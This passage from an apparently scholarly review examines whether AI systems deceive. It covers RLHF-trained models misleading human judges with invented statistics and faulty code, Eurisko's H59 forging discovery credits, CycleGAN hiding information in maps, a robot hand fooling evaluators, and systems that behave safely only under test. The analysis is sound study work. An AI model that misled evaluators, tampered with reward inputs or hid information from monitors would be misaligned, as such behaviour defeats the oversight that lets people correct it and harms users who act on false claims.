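Language models now take part in a similar kind of round trip. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to know what an activation, a long list of numbers inside a language model, represents. At the AI company Anthropic, they trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English, and another to turn the description back into the activation. If h is the activation, t the text and R the network that reads it, training minimises

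‖h − R(t)‖².

As with CycleGAN, this compares only the starting activation with the final one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noted that the formula doesn't require the text in between to be readable or related to what the activation represents. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method and named it after cycle consistency.

In CycleGAN, training can trace an error back through every pixel of the map to the first network, F. Here, the network that writes the text receives only a score for each description it tries, which probably makes a hidden code harder to develop but doesn't rule one out. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

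The researchers responded by first training the writing network on ordinary summaries, so that it started out writing readable English. They also added a penalty for drifting from that style. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, up from 30 to 40 per cent before the reconstruction training.

They then tested for a hidden code much as Chu and colleagues had, by altering the message and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes should destroy a code that depends on exact wording or order, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences did much more damage, as expected, because it removes content. The researchers concluded that there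 was little evidence of hidden encoding, though they thought enough further training would likely produce it.

Readable text can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation, so the claim about the model's decision could be wrong without making the reconstruction worse.

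Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measurements fit this argument. Their descriptions made many false claims about the text the model had been reading, at about the same rate throughout training. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction most. But deleting a false claim on a related subject, such as a historical source the text never mentioned, hurt it more than deleting an unrelated false claim, although both trends were noisy. Some false claims therefore seem to have carried useful information. Paraphrasing can't detect this, because a paraphrase repeats the false claim in other words.

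## Experiments in which the evaluator was a person

Since 2017, several groups have trained AI systems on human judgments or measured how often people accept a system's wrong answers. People accepted many false claims in these experiments. But the best-known study has serious faults in its training set-up, and some of the others never rewarded the system for misleading anyone.

### How people's choices become a score

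Most people can recognise a good backflip, but it is hard to write a formula for one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, therefore repeatedly asked non-experts to choose the better of two short clips of a system's behaviour. The non-experts gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and a reward model trained to predict their choices scored the rest.

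If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two clips with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a clip that leads by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The system then learns by trial and error to get high scores, and people compare new clips as its behaviour changes.

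OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. These took less than an hour of a person's time, or no more than four seconds per choice. The reward model gets no information about whether a clip shows a real success. If a failure looks like a success, people choose it and its score goes up.

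Developers now use the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots, with people comparing answers instead of clips. RLHF does not necessarily reward flattery in every case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of such comparisons and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

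### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI reported that some systems learned to trick their evaluators and gave one example, a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp. People judged the robot from video, and a flat image does not show how far the hand is from the camera.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth. OpenAI wrote that this solved the problem, but the evidence is a few sentences and a short animation. It did not report success rates from before or after the change, how many people judged the robot, or how many clips they misjudged.

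It is also unclear how much of the error was human. The reward model scored most of the robot's movements, and it could have given hovering a high score even if people would have rejected it. The fix suggests people were at fault, since the lines were there to help them. Showing people the same clips from the side and counting how many choices changed would have shown how much of the error was theirs.

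### Judges with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how accurately people judged a language model's answers from before and after training, which OpenAI had not done. They used tasks for which they knew the right answers.

In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

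The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated the students, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study. The correlation between this reward and human judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation among the judges (0.63).

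| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved, and with the general reward model it even fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces. When training used ratings of arguments, the judges were right less often than chance.

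According to the paper's abstract, acceptance of wrong answers rose by "24.1%" and "18.3%". These are percentage points; the relative increases were about 59 and 62 per cent. Both figures cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair.

Judges of the passages used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the errors. Most judges made more errors with the trained model (71 and 76 per cent in the two question-answering experiments, and 90 per cent in programming). Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and these gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The effect therefore depended on what training rewarded.

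The judges' comments suggested that training had made the model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

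### What the model and its reward model could not read

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disagreed. During training, neither reward model for the passage questions received the passage. The model that answered the questions received at most the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage, and the full passages averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened and full passages, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked enough information to determine the answer.

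The model could therefore do little but guess. On two-option questions, its accuracy was about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time. More persuasive arguments could still raise the score, and the reward model could not check them.

They then retrained with the general reward model and full passages, using a newer language model that could fit the longer text and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, the opposite of the original result.

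It is less clear which change made the difference. When they removed most of the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible. Their criterion for gaming was also narrow, since it required accuracy to fall. A model that kept guessing with the same accuracy while its arguments grew more persuasive would not have met this criterion, even though it could have misled more people. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges.

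The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues would have been somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two fixed tests, so the result is not a direct demonstration of training on human preferences.

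Wen and colleagues responded that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. This argument has some merit, since a passage of 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, takes about a quarter of an hour to read, and the judges had three minutes. But a judge could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The paper also did not mention that the passages were missing or cut.

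People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and those judgments remain valid. They show what can happen when training rewards arguments without checking them against the facts. They are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, although *The Policy Cliff* cited them as a "powerful, real-world demonstration". Chandna and colleagues accepted that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and disputed only whether this experiment showed how strong the effect is in practice.

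### Shoppers who learned the truth later

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised shoppers on products whose features only it could see, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The researchers trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. In both cases, a larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

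The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet and could ask about the product and its price before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
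| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for a suitable product, with a lower score if a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. On average, people advised by the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Yet their immediate ratings were almost the same as those for the other chatbot, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have seen no problem.

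Liang and colleagues did not have people test the chatbot before this training, so the human results compare two kinds of training but do not show how much either one changed the chatbot. Their simulations help here, because they show that the customer's satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings while the real benefit fell.

### Errors without any reward for causing them

People also accept false answers from models not trained to mislead them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told judges that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right. The judges read its answers and researched the questions online, and afterwards they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

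Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people spot errors. Participants judged eight answers to difficult exam problems, half of them wrong, with about 25 people for each type of explanation. The researchers concluded that explanations arguing for an answer make people accept it whether or not it is right, but their figures support this only weakly. The published precision and recall imply that people accepted about 53 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation and 58 per cent with one arguing for the answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Acceptance of correct answers rose much more, from 61 to 75 per cent. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted about 47 per cent of the wrong ones.

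The most detailed measurements come from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for an assigned answer to questions about science, logic and probability, and allowed it to state falsehoods. In one experiment with 420 students, each student first gave a correct answer, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and GPT-4.5 then argued for a wrong one. After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42 per cent switched to the wrong answer, compared with only 17 per cent when the assistant stated the wrong answer without arguing for it.

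An assistant's record of wrong answers made it less persuasive only when people were told about it. In another experiment, students discussed four questions with the assistant and then a fifth on which they were unsure. Without feedback, the assistant persuaded 89 per cent of them on the fifth question if it had argued for the wrong answer all four times, and 90 per cent if it had been right all four times. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61 and 95 per cent.

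People were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any record, it changed the minds of 84 per cent of students when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong, on questions where they had been confident. Where they were unsure, Jones and colleagues found no advantage for true answers.

The students who got feedback recognised that the assistant was often wrong, but did not recognise why. On a seven-point scale, those with the consistently wrong assistant rated "made errors" 5.7 on average and "was instructed to mislead" 5.9.

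### What the systems had to go on

The experiments differ in what people came to believe, whether training encouraged it, and how much information the system had about its judge.

| Experiment | Who was misled, and about what | Did training reward it? | Information about the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot hand (OpenAI) | People comparing clips, about whether the hand held the object | Yes, through a reward model | None reported, apart from the score |
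| Passage questions (Wen and colleagues) | Paid judges, about which answer was correct | Yes, through a reward model without the passage | None reported, apart from the score |
| Programming (Wen and colleagues) | Students, about whether a program worked | Yes, through tests that imitated human checking | None reported, apart from the score |
| Shopping advice (Liang and colleagues) | Study participants, about a product's features | Yes, through a simulated customer's ratings | The customer's questions |
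| Online research (Recchia and colleagues) | Study participants, about whether answers were correct | Not in the experiment | None reported |
| Explanations (Palod and colleagues) | Study participants, about whether answers were correct | Not in the experiment | None reported |
| Persuasion (Jones and colleagues) | Students, about science, logic and probability | No, the researchers asked for it | The student's messages and an instruction to persuade |

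None of these studies reported testing whether the system had an internal representation of the judge. The robot did not need one, because it began by moving at random and training favoured whatever movements scored well. The reward model predicted people's choices, but it was a separate network that scored the robot.

The programming results are harder to interpret, because some faulty programs passed tests that students wrote after training ended. Wen and colleagues suggested that the model may have learned to predict such tests. A simpler explanation is that training favoured programs that work on easy inputs, and the students tried easy inputs.

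Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to look for signs that the programming model was misleading people. The probe worked almost perfectly on a different model, which other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. On Wen and colleagues' own model it did little better than chance. Another probe might have succeeded, so the result doesn't settle whether the model's internal activity reflected that its programs were wrong. It also provides no evidence about the judge, because the probe's task was to detect bad programs.

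GPT-4.5 had the most explicit information about the person it was misleading. It was instructed to persuade the student as effectively as possible and was told that the student had agreed to temporary deception. It also had the text of their earlier conversations, so it could refer to what the student had said.

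## Whether the two cases belong with fooled human evaluators

Training rewarded the robot hand for making people think it had grasped an object. H59 put false credits into a record that a program read, while CycleGAN rebuilt its photographs as accurately as its loss indicated. All three count as specification gaming because each scored well without achieving what its designers wanted. Tampering and deception have narrower definitions, which separate the three cases but do not all divide them in the same way.

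### Tampering with a score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. Exploiting a badly designed reward isn't reward tampering if the agent leaves the reward function and its inputs alone.

They illustrated the idea with a simple game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is

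a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designer wants only diamonds, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that switch a and b between 1 and −1. It gets the most reward by setting both to 1 and collecting everything. In another version, the agent can't change a or b, but it can add fake diamonds to what the reward function observes, as if it had stuck small pictures on a camera lens. The formula then calculates the reward correctly, but from false information. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering.

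A reward function relies on a relationship between its input and the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent tampers with the input if it pushes this relationship outside the range the designers intended. Some variation is harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something else.

### False beliefs, intended or not

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An AI can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own if it causes false beliefs in a regular pattern, not just through occasional mistakes, and the pattern exists because the system was optimising for something other than the truth.

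Philosophers have traditionally counted an act as deception only if it is intentional. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a version of this definition that Ward and others had adapted for software. Under that version, an agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the statement and it is false, and S does not believe it.

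Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. T believes a statement if T acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false. S intends an outcome if S would be willing to behave differently with that outcome guaranteed anyway.

In their war game, for example, an agent that may be strong or weak either defends or retreats, and its opponent attacks if it sees a retreat. The agent scores 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength. Retreating suits a weak agent, but the opponent would then attack, so the agent would score only 1. It scores 2 by defending. If the opponent could never attack, the weak agent would retreat instead and score 3. This shows that it defends in order to prevent the attack, and the opponent wrongly treats it as strong.

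### Deception in animals without intentions

Biologists need a definition of deception that also covers insects. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) used this example in *Deception* to show that deception doesn't always require complex mental states.

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, count a signal as deceptive if the receiver responds to it in a way that benefits the sender, the response would be appropriate if the signal had its usual meaning, and that meaning is false on this occasion. An alarm call usually means that a predator is near, so an animal that gives a false one to scare rivals away from food is deceiving them. An animal that calls by mistake and gains nothing has only made an error. Searcy and Nowicki call this kind of deception functional and consider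 mental states largely irrelevant to it, because a false alarm has the same costs and benefits whether or not the caller can form an intention.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms analyzed deception in terms of probabilities. Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that, on his account, a signal misleads if it makes the true state of the world less probable for the receiver, or a false one more probable. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms wanted a theory that would apply even to bacteria, and Fallis and Lewis suggest in a footnote that people might also speak of deceiving simple machines.

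Artiga and Paternotte dropped the requirements that the sender benefit and the receiver lose. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, and it doesn't have to be a signal. A sea dragon that looks like seaweed qualifies. *Deception as Mimicry*, a later defence of this theory, argues that studying deception through signalling games has tended to suggest the wrong kind of definition.

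### Where each definition puts the three cases

| Definition | H59 | CycleGAN | Robot hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification gaming (Krakovna and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward tampering (Everitt and colleagues) | Yes, through false input | No | Arguable |
| Systematic false beliefs (Park and colleagues) | Not in a person, except as a side effect | Not in a person, except as a side effect | Yes |
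| Intentional deception, judged by behaviour (Sahbane and colleagues) | No evidence | Only of the discriminator | Probably |
| Functional deception (Searcy and Nowicki) | Yes, if code can be a receiver | Only of the discriminator | Yes |

The surprising entry is "Probably" for the robot hand under intentional deception. People acted as though they had seen a grasp, and they would have chosen differently if they had seen the gap between the hand and the object. If they had approved of every clip, training would not have favored hovering over grasping, so their approval counts as intended. The remaining condition is that the robot did not believe it was holding the object, which is automatically true of a system with no beliefs.

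The robot wasn't too simple for the definition either, because the agents in the war game also learned by a minimal form of trial and error. Most people would still hesitate to say that the robot meant to fool anyone. The behavioural tests concern what a system would do under other conditions and don't require it to represent what someone else believes.

Whether the hand also tampered with its reward depends on how one describes the designers' intentions. Everitt and colleagues discussed a similar case, in which an agent puts a picture in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so in one sense it hasn't changed. They therefore defined tampering by what the image indicates about the task. By that measure, the hovering hand made the image a poor indicator of whether the hand had grasped the object. But any hand that reaches for an object may block the camera's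 view of it, and designers who choose a single camera presumably accept some of that.

The system had a second route to the reward. People's choices trained the reward model, so each misjudged clip could make the model less accurate. Everitt and colleagues class interference with this kind of training as tampering with the reward function. They acknowledge that nobody can identify such tampering from the system's behaviour without also specifying which part of the world is the reward function and what its designers were relying on.

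### A false record in plain view

H59 fits the definition of input tampering well. The lists of discoverers were an input to the ratings, and H59 made them inaccurate. Adding a name was not improper in itself, but H59's entries were outside the intended range because it had contributed nothing to the discoveries.

H59's actions were also not hidden, because its name was in a slot that people and other rules could read. A rule that looked for patterns in these records might have detected that H59 was listed on every good conjecture.

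Eurisko could store a justification along with a value. But the justification Lenat described concerned accuracy, such as whether the program had worked out the value under a severe time limit. It would not have shown whether a rule deserved credit.

A false statement can deceive without being hidden, as a forged signature does. What matters is how the reader uses it, and Skyrms's approach makes this easier to see. His measure of the information that a signal carries about a state is

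log₂ [P(state, given the signal) ÷ P(state)].

Take the invented example again, in which ten productive rules make three conjectures each and H59 adds its name to all 30. For any one conjecture, the probability that a rule picked at random from the eleven discovered it is 1/11. The records now contain 60 names, of which 30 are correct. If the rating code treats all names alike, reading a rule's name on a conjecture should raise the probability that it was the discoverer to 1/2. Each name then carries

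log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/11) ≈ 2.46 bits,

compared with log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, if every name were correct. H59 has cost the records one bit per name, but they are still worth reading. This is close to what Searcy and Nowicki call "honest on average", meaning that receivers do better by using a signal than by ignoring it, even though some senders abuse it.

For H59's own name, the rise from 1/11 to 1/2 is in the wrong direction, so the name misleads. Code that kept separate statistics for each rule and had some independent evidence of the source of each discovery would learn to ignore H59's name. The deception, if that is the word, therefore depended as much on the rating code's inability to learn as on what H59 wrote.

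Under the functional definitions, a false credit has misleading as its function only if the practice persisted because it misled. That is likely, since a high Worth helped a rule survive, but nobody reported whether Eurisko ever kept H59 over a rule that took no false credit. The same gap in the record explains "No evidence" under intentional deception. H59 was a fixed piece of code that would have kept writing its name even if its Worth had been guaranteed, and Eurisko as a whole gained nothing from the false credits.

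### A reconstruction that was real

The rebuilt photograph really was almost identical to the original, so nothing false went into CycleGAN's cycle check. F influenced G, which helped produce the score, but CycleGAN's designers intended G to learn from F's maps, so this was not tampering.

People drew the wrong conclusion from the low loss. They reasoned, roughly, that because a good translation can be reversed, a translation that can be reversed is probably good. That doesn't follow, and the premise is also false for aerial photographs and street maps.

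Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, shows why. It gives the least information a channel must carry to keep errors below a chosen level. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* applies it to a game with three equally likely states, in which a receiver can always be right only if the signals carry at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Reconstructing a point on a roof that is equally likely to be black or white requires one bit, and an ordinary street map supplies none, so the low loss was itself a sign that something was wrong.

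There was no deception between F and G. Skyrms's definition requires the sender to gain at the receiver's expense, but F and G shared the cycle-consistency loss, so whatever helped one helped the other. Martínez sees a sender and receiver as jointly running a channel, and objects that even a fair arrangement between them can count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition. CycleGAN is an easier case than those he had in mind, because F and G had no conflict of interest over the reconstruction.

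Oddly, by Skyrms's test, an honest map can mislead G much more than a map with a hidden signal that G can read. Suppose three photographs are equally likely and an ordinary map fits two of them. On seeing the map, a reader should raise the probability of each matching photograph from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those photographs is wrong, so the map is misleading by Skyrms's test. With the hidden signal, G can raise the true photograph's probability to nearly 1, which leaves almost no probability for the wrong ones.

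Fallis and Lewis concluded from results like this that Skyrms's test is too broad. In one of their examples, a female animal truthfully signals that she is one of two types, but the signal still counts as misleading because it makes the wrong type more probable. The test is also wrong about both of CycleGAN's maps, since it counts the one the designers wanted as misleading but doesn't count the one they didn't want.

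It is also hard to say what false belief the map gave a human viewer. Street maps normally omit the dots on a roof, so a viewer who saw plain grey learned nothing false about the building. At most, the viewer wrongly assumed that the picture contained only what was visible. Searcy and Nowicki were reluctant to count withheld information as deception even among animals. An animal that calls others only when it finds a lot of food does not break that convention by staying silent about a small amount. Likewise, a map that leaves out roof dots follows the conventions of maps.

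Making the dots faint instead of plain black was a way to keep passing the remaining evaluator, the discriminator, which is why the CycleGAN case appears in the table under both intentional and functional deception.

### The case for a single category

In all three cases, a score decided which behaviour survived, and that behaviour defeated the score's purpose. Fallis and Lewis note that when a misleading signal benefits its sender, the signal is no accident, because something reinforces it. Training can provide this reinforcement, as natural selection can. The evidence for reinforcement is strongest for CycleGAN, whose loss formula directly rewards the hidden details, and weakest for H59.

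Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) go furthest towards treating such cases alike in their large survey, also titled *AI Deception*. They allow the receiver of a deceptive signal to be a person, another AI or an evaluation system. They count the boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same blocks as deceptive, describing it as a sender that influenced its reward function. H59 and CycleGAN seem to qualify on the same basis.

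But the boat did hit the blocks, and the reward function counted the hits correctly. Like CycleGAN, the boat met a bad criterion without misreporting anything. If that is deception, then so is almost every case of specification gaming, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The example also fits poorly with the survey's own formal definition, which requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, because neither the boat nor H59 has a belief to compare.

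People did form false impressions in both cases, which is another argument for grouping them with fooled human evaluators, but neither system benefited from those impressions. Lenat's team took H59's rating of 999 as a sign of an important discovery, and viewers took CycleGAN's maps to be clean. The team's excitement led them to inspect H59 and then protect some of the code, which was the worst outcome for the rule. What viewers thought of the maps had no effect on CycleGAN's loss. Searcy and Nowicki would call a false signal with no benefit to its sender an error, and Park and colleagues require the false beliefs to be a means to some outcome. The robot hand, by contrast, earned its score because viewers were mistaken.

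The most persuasive argument for including CycleGAN is that its discriminator judged pictures by their appearance, as did the people watching the robot. The discriminator had no map of the same place to compare with the picture, just as the people had no side view. In both cases, training changed what the judge saw until the judge approved. The faint pattern is like camouflage, such as the sea dragon's resemblance to seaweed.

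The analogy with human evaluators doesn't hold because CycleGAN's designers wanted the generators to produce images that the discriminator would take for real. That verdict is false for every generated map, even a perfect translation, so a fooled discriminator is a normal result of this kind of training and doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. In the robot case, the failure was that the people watching approved a grasp that hadn't succeeded.

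### The case against, and how far theories of signalling answer it

The functional definitions of deception depend only on how the receiver responds, so they can apply to H59 even though a stored number can't believe anything. Eurisko's rating code raised a rule's Worth when it found the rule's name on a good conjecture, which was the right response if the name was correct.

In their survey, Park and colleagues set a precedent by counting a case as deception even though the "victim" was a mechanical procedure. Simulated organisms were subject to an automatic test meant to remove the fast-replicating ones, and they evolved to replicate slowly during the test. Park and colleagues' examples are therefore broader than their definition, which refers to false beliefs.

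This answer implies that any device that responds to a false sign can be deceived, so a person who holds a lighter under a thermostat deceives the thermostat. Some people will accept that, and others will take it as a reason to reserve the word "deceive" for creatures with minds. The answer also works only for H59, because CycleGAN's cycle check was right to give a low penalty to an accurate reconstruction.

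The faintness of CycleGAN's signal had the function of getting past the discriminator, by the standard biologists apply to camouflage. Camouflage is a by-product of predators eating whatever they can see, and biologists still say its function is to prevent detection. Theories of function therefore offer a good reply to another objection, that nothing made the signal faint in order to hide it because its faintness was a by-product of the discriminator rejecting unrealistic maps.

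But the reply is weaker than it may seem, because the pattern's details served instead to give G accurate information. People had trouble seeing the pattern only because maps that satisfied the discriminator also tended to look plain to people.

As far as anyone knows, neither system modelled an observer. Critics could also raise this as an objection, but it doesn't distinguish the two systems from the robot hand. Park and colleagues called the hand's behaviour deception while noting that the AI was not "explicitly aware of the human evaluator", and they attributed the behaviour to the structure of the training. Some philosophers no longer require an intention even from people. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) argues that certain human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. The lack of a modelled observer is a good reason to deny that the systems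 schemed, but it doesn't settle whether they belong with the cases of fooled human evaluators.

Theories of signalling do not answer the objection that the cases need different repairs. Lenat's team protected some of Eurisko's code from modification. Researchers working on CycleGAN added noise to the map, filtered it or gave the details a separate channel. OpenAI drew lines in the scene so that people could judge depth. None of these repairs would have helped with the other problems. Write-protecting CycleGAN's loss would not have helped, because nothing had altered it, and a better view of Eurisko's screen would not have corrected the ratings. Functional definitions can't predict the repair because they classify a case by its effect on a receiver, regardless of how the effect came about.

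One could reply that cases with human evaluators need different repairs too, but those repairs have more in common with each other than with a filter between two networks. The robot's judges needed depth cues, and the shopping chatbot improved when its ratings came after the customer learned how the purchase turned out. Both repairs gave the evaluator better information about the outcome.

H59 falls somewhere in between, because the team could have stopped it either by preventing rules from writing false credits or by giving the rating code independent evidence of who had made a discovery. The second fix would resemble giving a human judge a better view. Everitt and colleagues considered isolating or encrypting the process that computes a reward, which is close to what Lenat's team did. They did not expect such barriers to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, and preferred to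 design agents that gain nothing from tampering. In Eurisko, such a design would have kept a rule from raising its rating by adding its name to the credits.

### What people have called them

The people who studied the two systems firsthand chose their words fairly carefully. Lenat wrote of "finessing". Johnson, a journalist, wrote that the rule had learned how to cheat, but qualified this with "in effect".

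Chu and colleagues put "hide" and "cheat" in quotation marks and did not use the word "deception" in their paper. They took most of their other terms from research on attacks against neural networks, and they wrote that CycleGAN "sidesteps" the mismatch between maps and photographs.

The word "deception" does appear in the name of the workshop where Chu and colleagues presented the paper, "Machine Deception". Their workshop abstract again puts "hide" in quotation marks. The workshop's name could refer to machines that deceive or to machines that are deceived. The paper's main comparison is with adversarial examples, so it would have suited a workshop on the second subject just as well. Its acceptance there is therefore weak evidence that anyone had classified CycleGAN as a deceiver.

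Later writers used stronger language. The 2019 blog post *cyclegan deception* uses "deception" without qualification in its title, and Dharna and colleagues wrote of collusion. "Collusion" is more accurate, because it describes what F and G did together and doesn't require anyone to have been given a false belief.

Park and colleagues list the robot hand among special-purpose systems that learned to deceive, along with programs that bluffed at poker or made false promises in the board game *Diplomacy*. They don't list Eurisko or CycleGAN, but both cases seem to meet their practical test for deception, which is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human being. A scientist who added his name to every important paper in his field would be committing fraud, and a student who had to redraw a photograph from a street map would be cheating if he had written notes on the map in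 invisible ink.

But these comparisons involve knowledge that the programs lacked. The scientist is a fraud partly because he knows that he did not do the work, and the student knows what the exercise is for. Park and colleagues meant to set aside questions about what a system knows, but a test based on how people judge each other tends to bring them back.

Chu and colleagues advised caution in designing any loss function that passes one network's output through another, because one network may take advantage of the other's sensitivity to adversarial inputs. This advice holds whatever one calls the behaviour. Their two common examples were generative adversarial networks in general and losses that compare images using another network's internal features.

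### Would either count as a warning of worse deception?

Park and colleagues describe the dangers of AI deception in general terms, without H59 or CycleGAN in mind. One danger they describe is a system that behaves safely during testing so that developers will release it. They compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which kept their emissions low only during official tests and otherwise emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

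Neither case meets that description. H59 kept adding its name while Lenat's team monitored it closely, which is how they caught it. CycleGAN hid details in a map it made from a photograph it had never been trained on, when no score depended on the result. A system that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it is much easier to investigate. The robot hand doesn't meet the description either, since nothing suggests that it distinguished between being judged and not.

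Chen and colleagues offer a more detailed test for separating deception from errors that happen to be useful. A deceptive signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it should recur reliably and grow stronger over time, and experiments should show that it changes the receiver's beliefs and actions to the sender's advantage.

H59 does fairly well on the first, because it put its name only on conjectures with a high Worth. It did this every time such a conjecture appeared, but nobody recorded whether the pattern grew stronger. There was no experiment, although a simple one would have been to remove H59's false credits and recalculate its Worth. Lenat did not report trying this.

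CycleGAN has the opposite record. The signal recurred with nearly every photograph, and G became easier to control with faint patterns as training went on. Chu and colleagues ran many experiments, but these measured the signal's effect on G, which received accurate information, rather than on the discriminator, which is the relevant receiver here. To test whether the discriminator scored the images well because the hidden pattern was faint, researchers could gradually strengthen the pattern and record when the score fell. Chu and colleagues reported no such test.

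The survey also holds that a system can deceive only if it can perceive its situation, plan, and carry out the plan. H59 could inspect conjectures and write in their records, but there is no sign that it or CycleGAN planned anything. Both fail this standard, but so does the boat that Chen and colleagues use as an example. Their definition doesn't require intention, but the abilities they list include much of what people normally mean by it.

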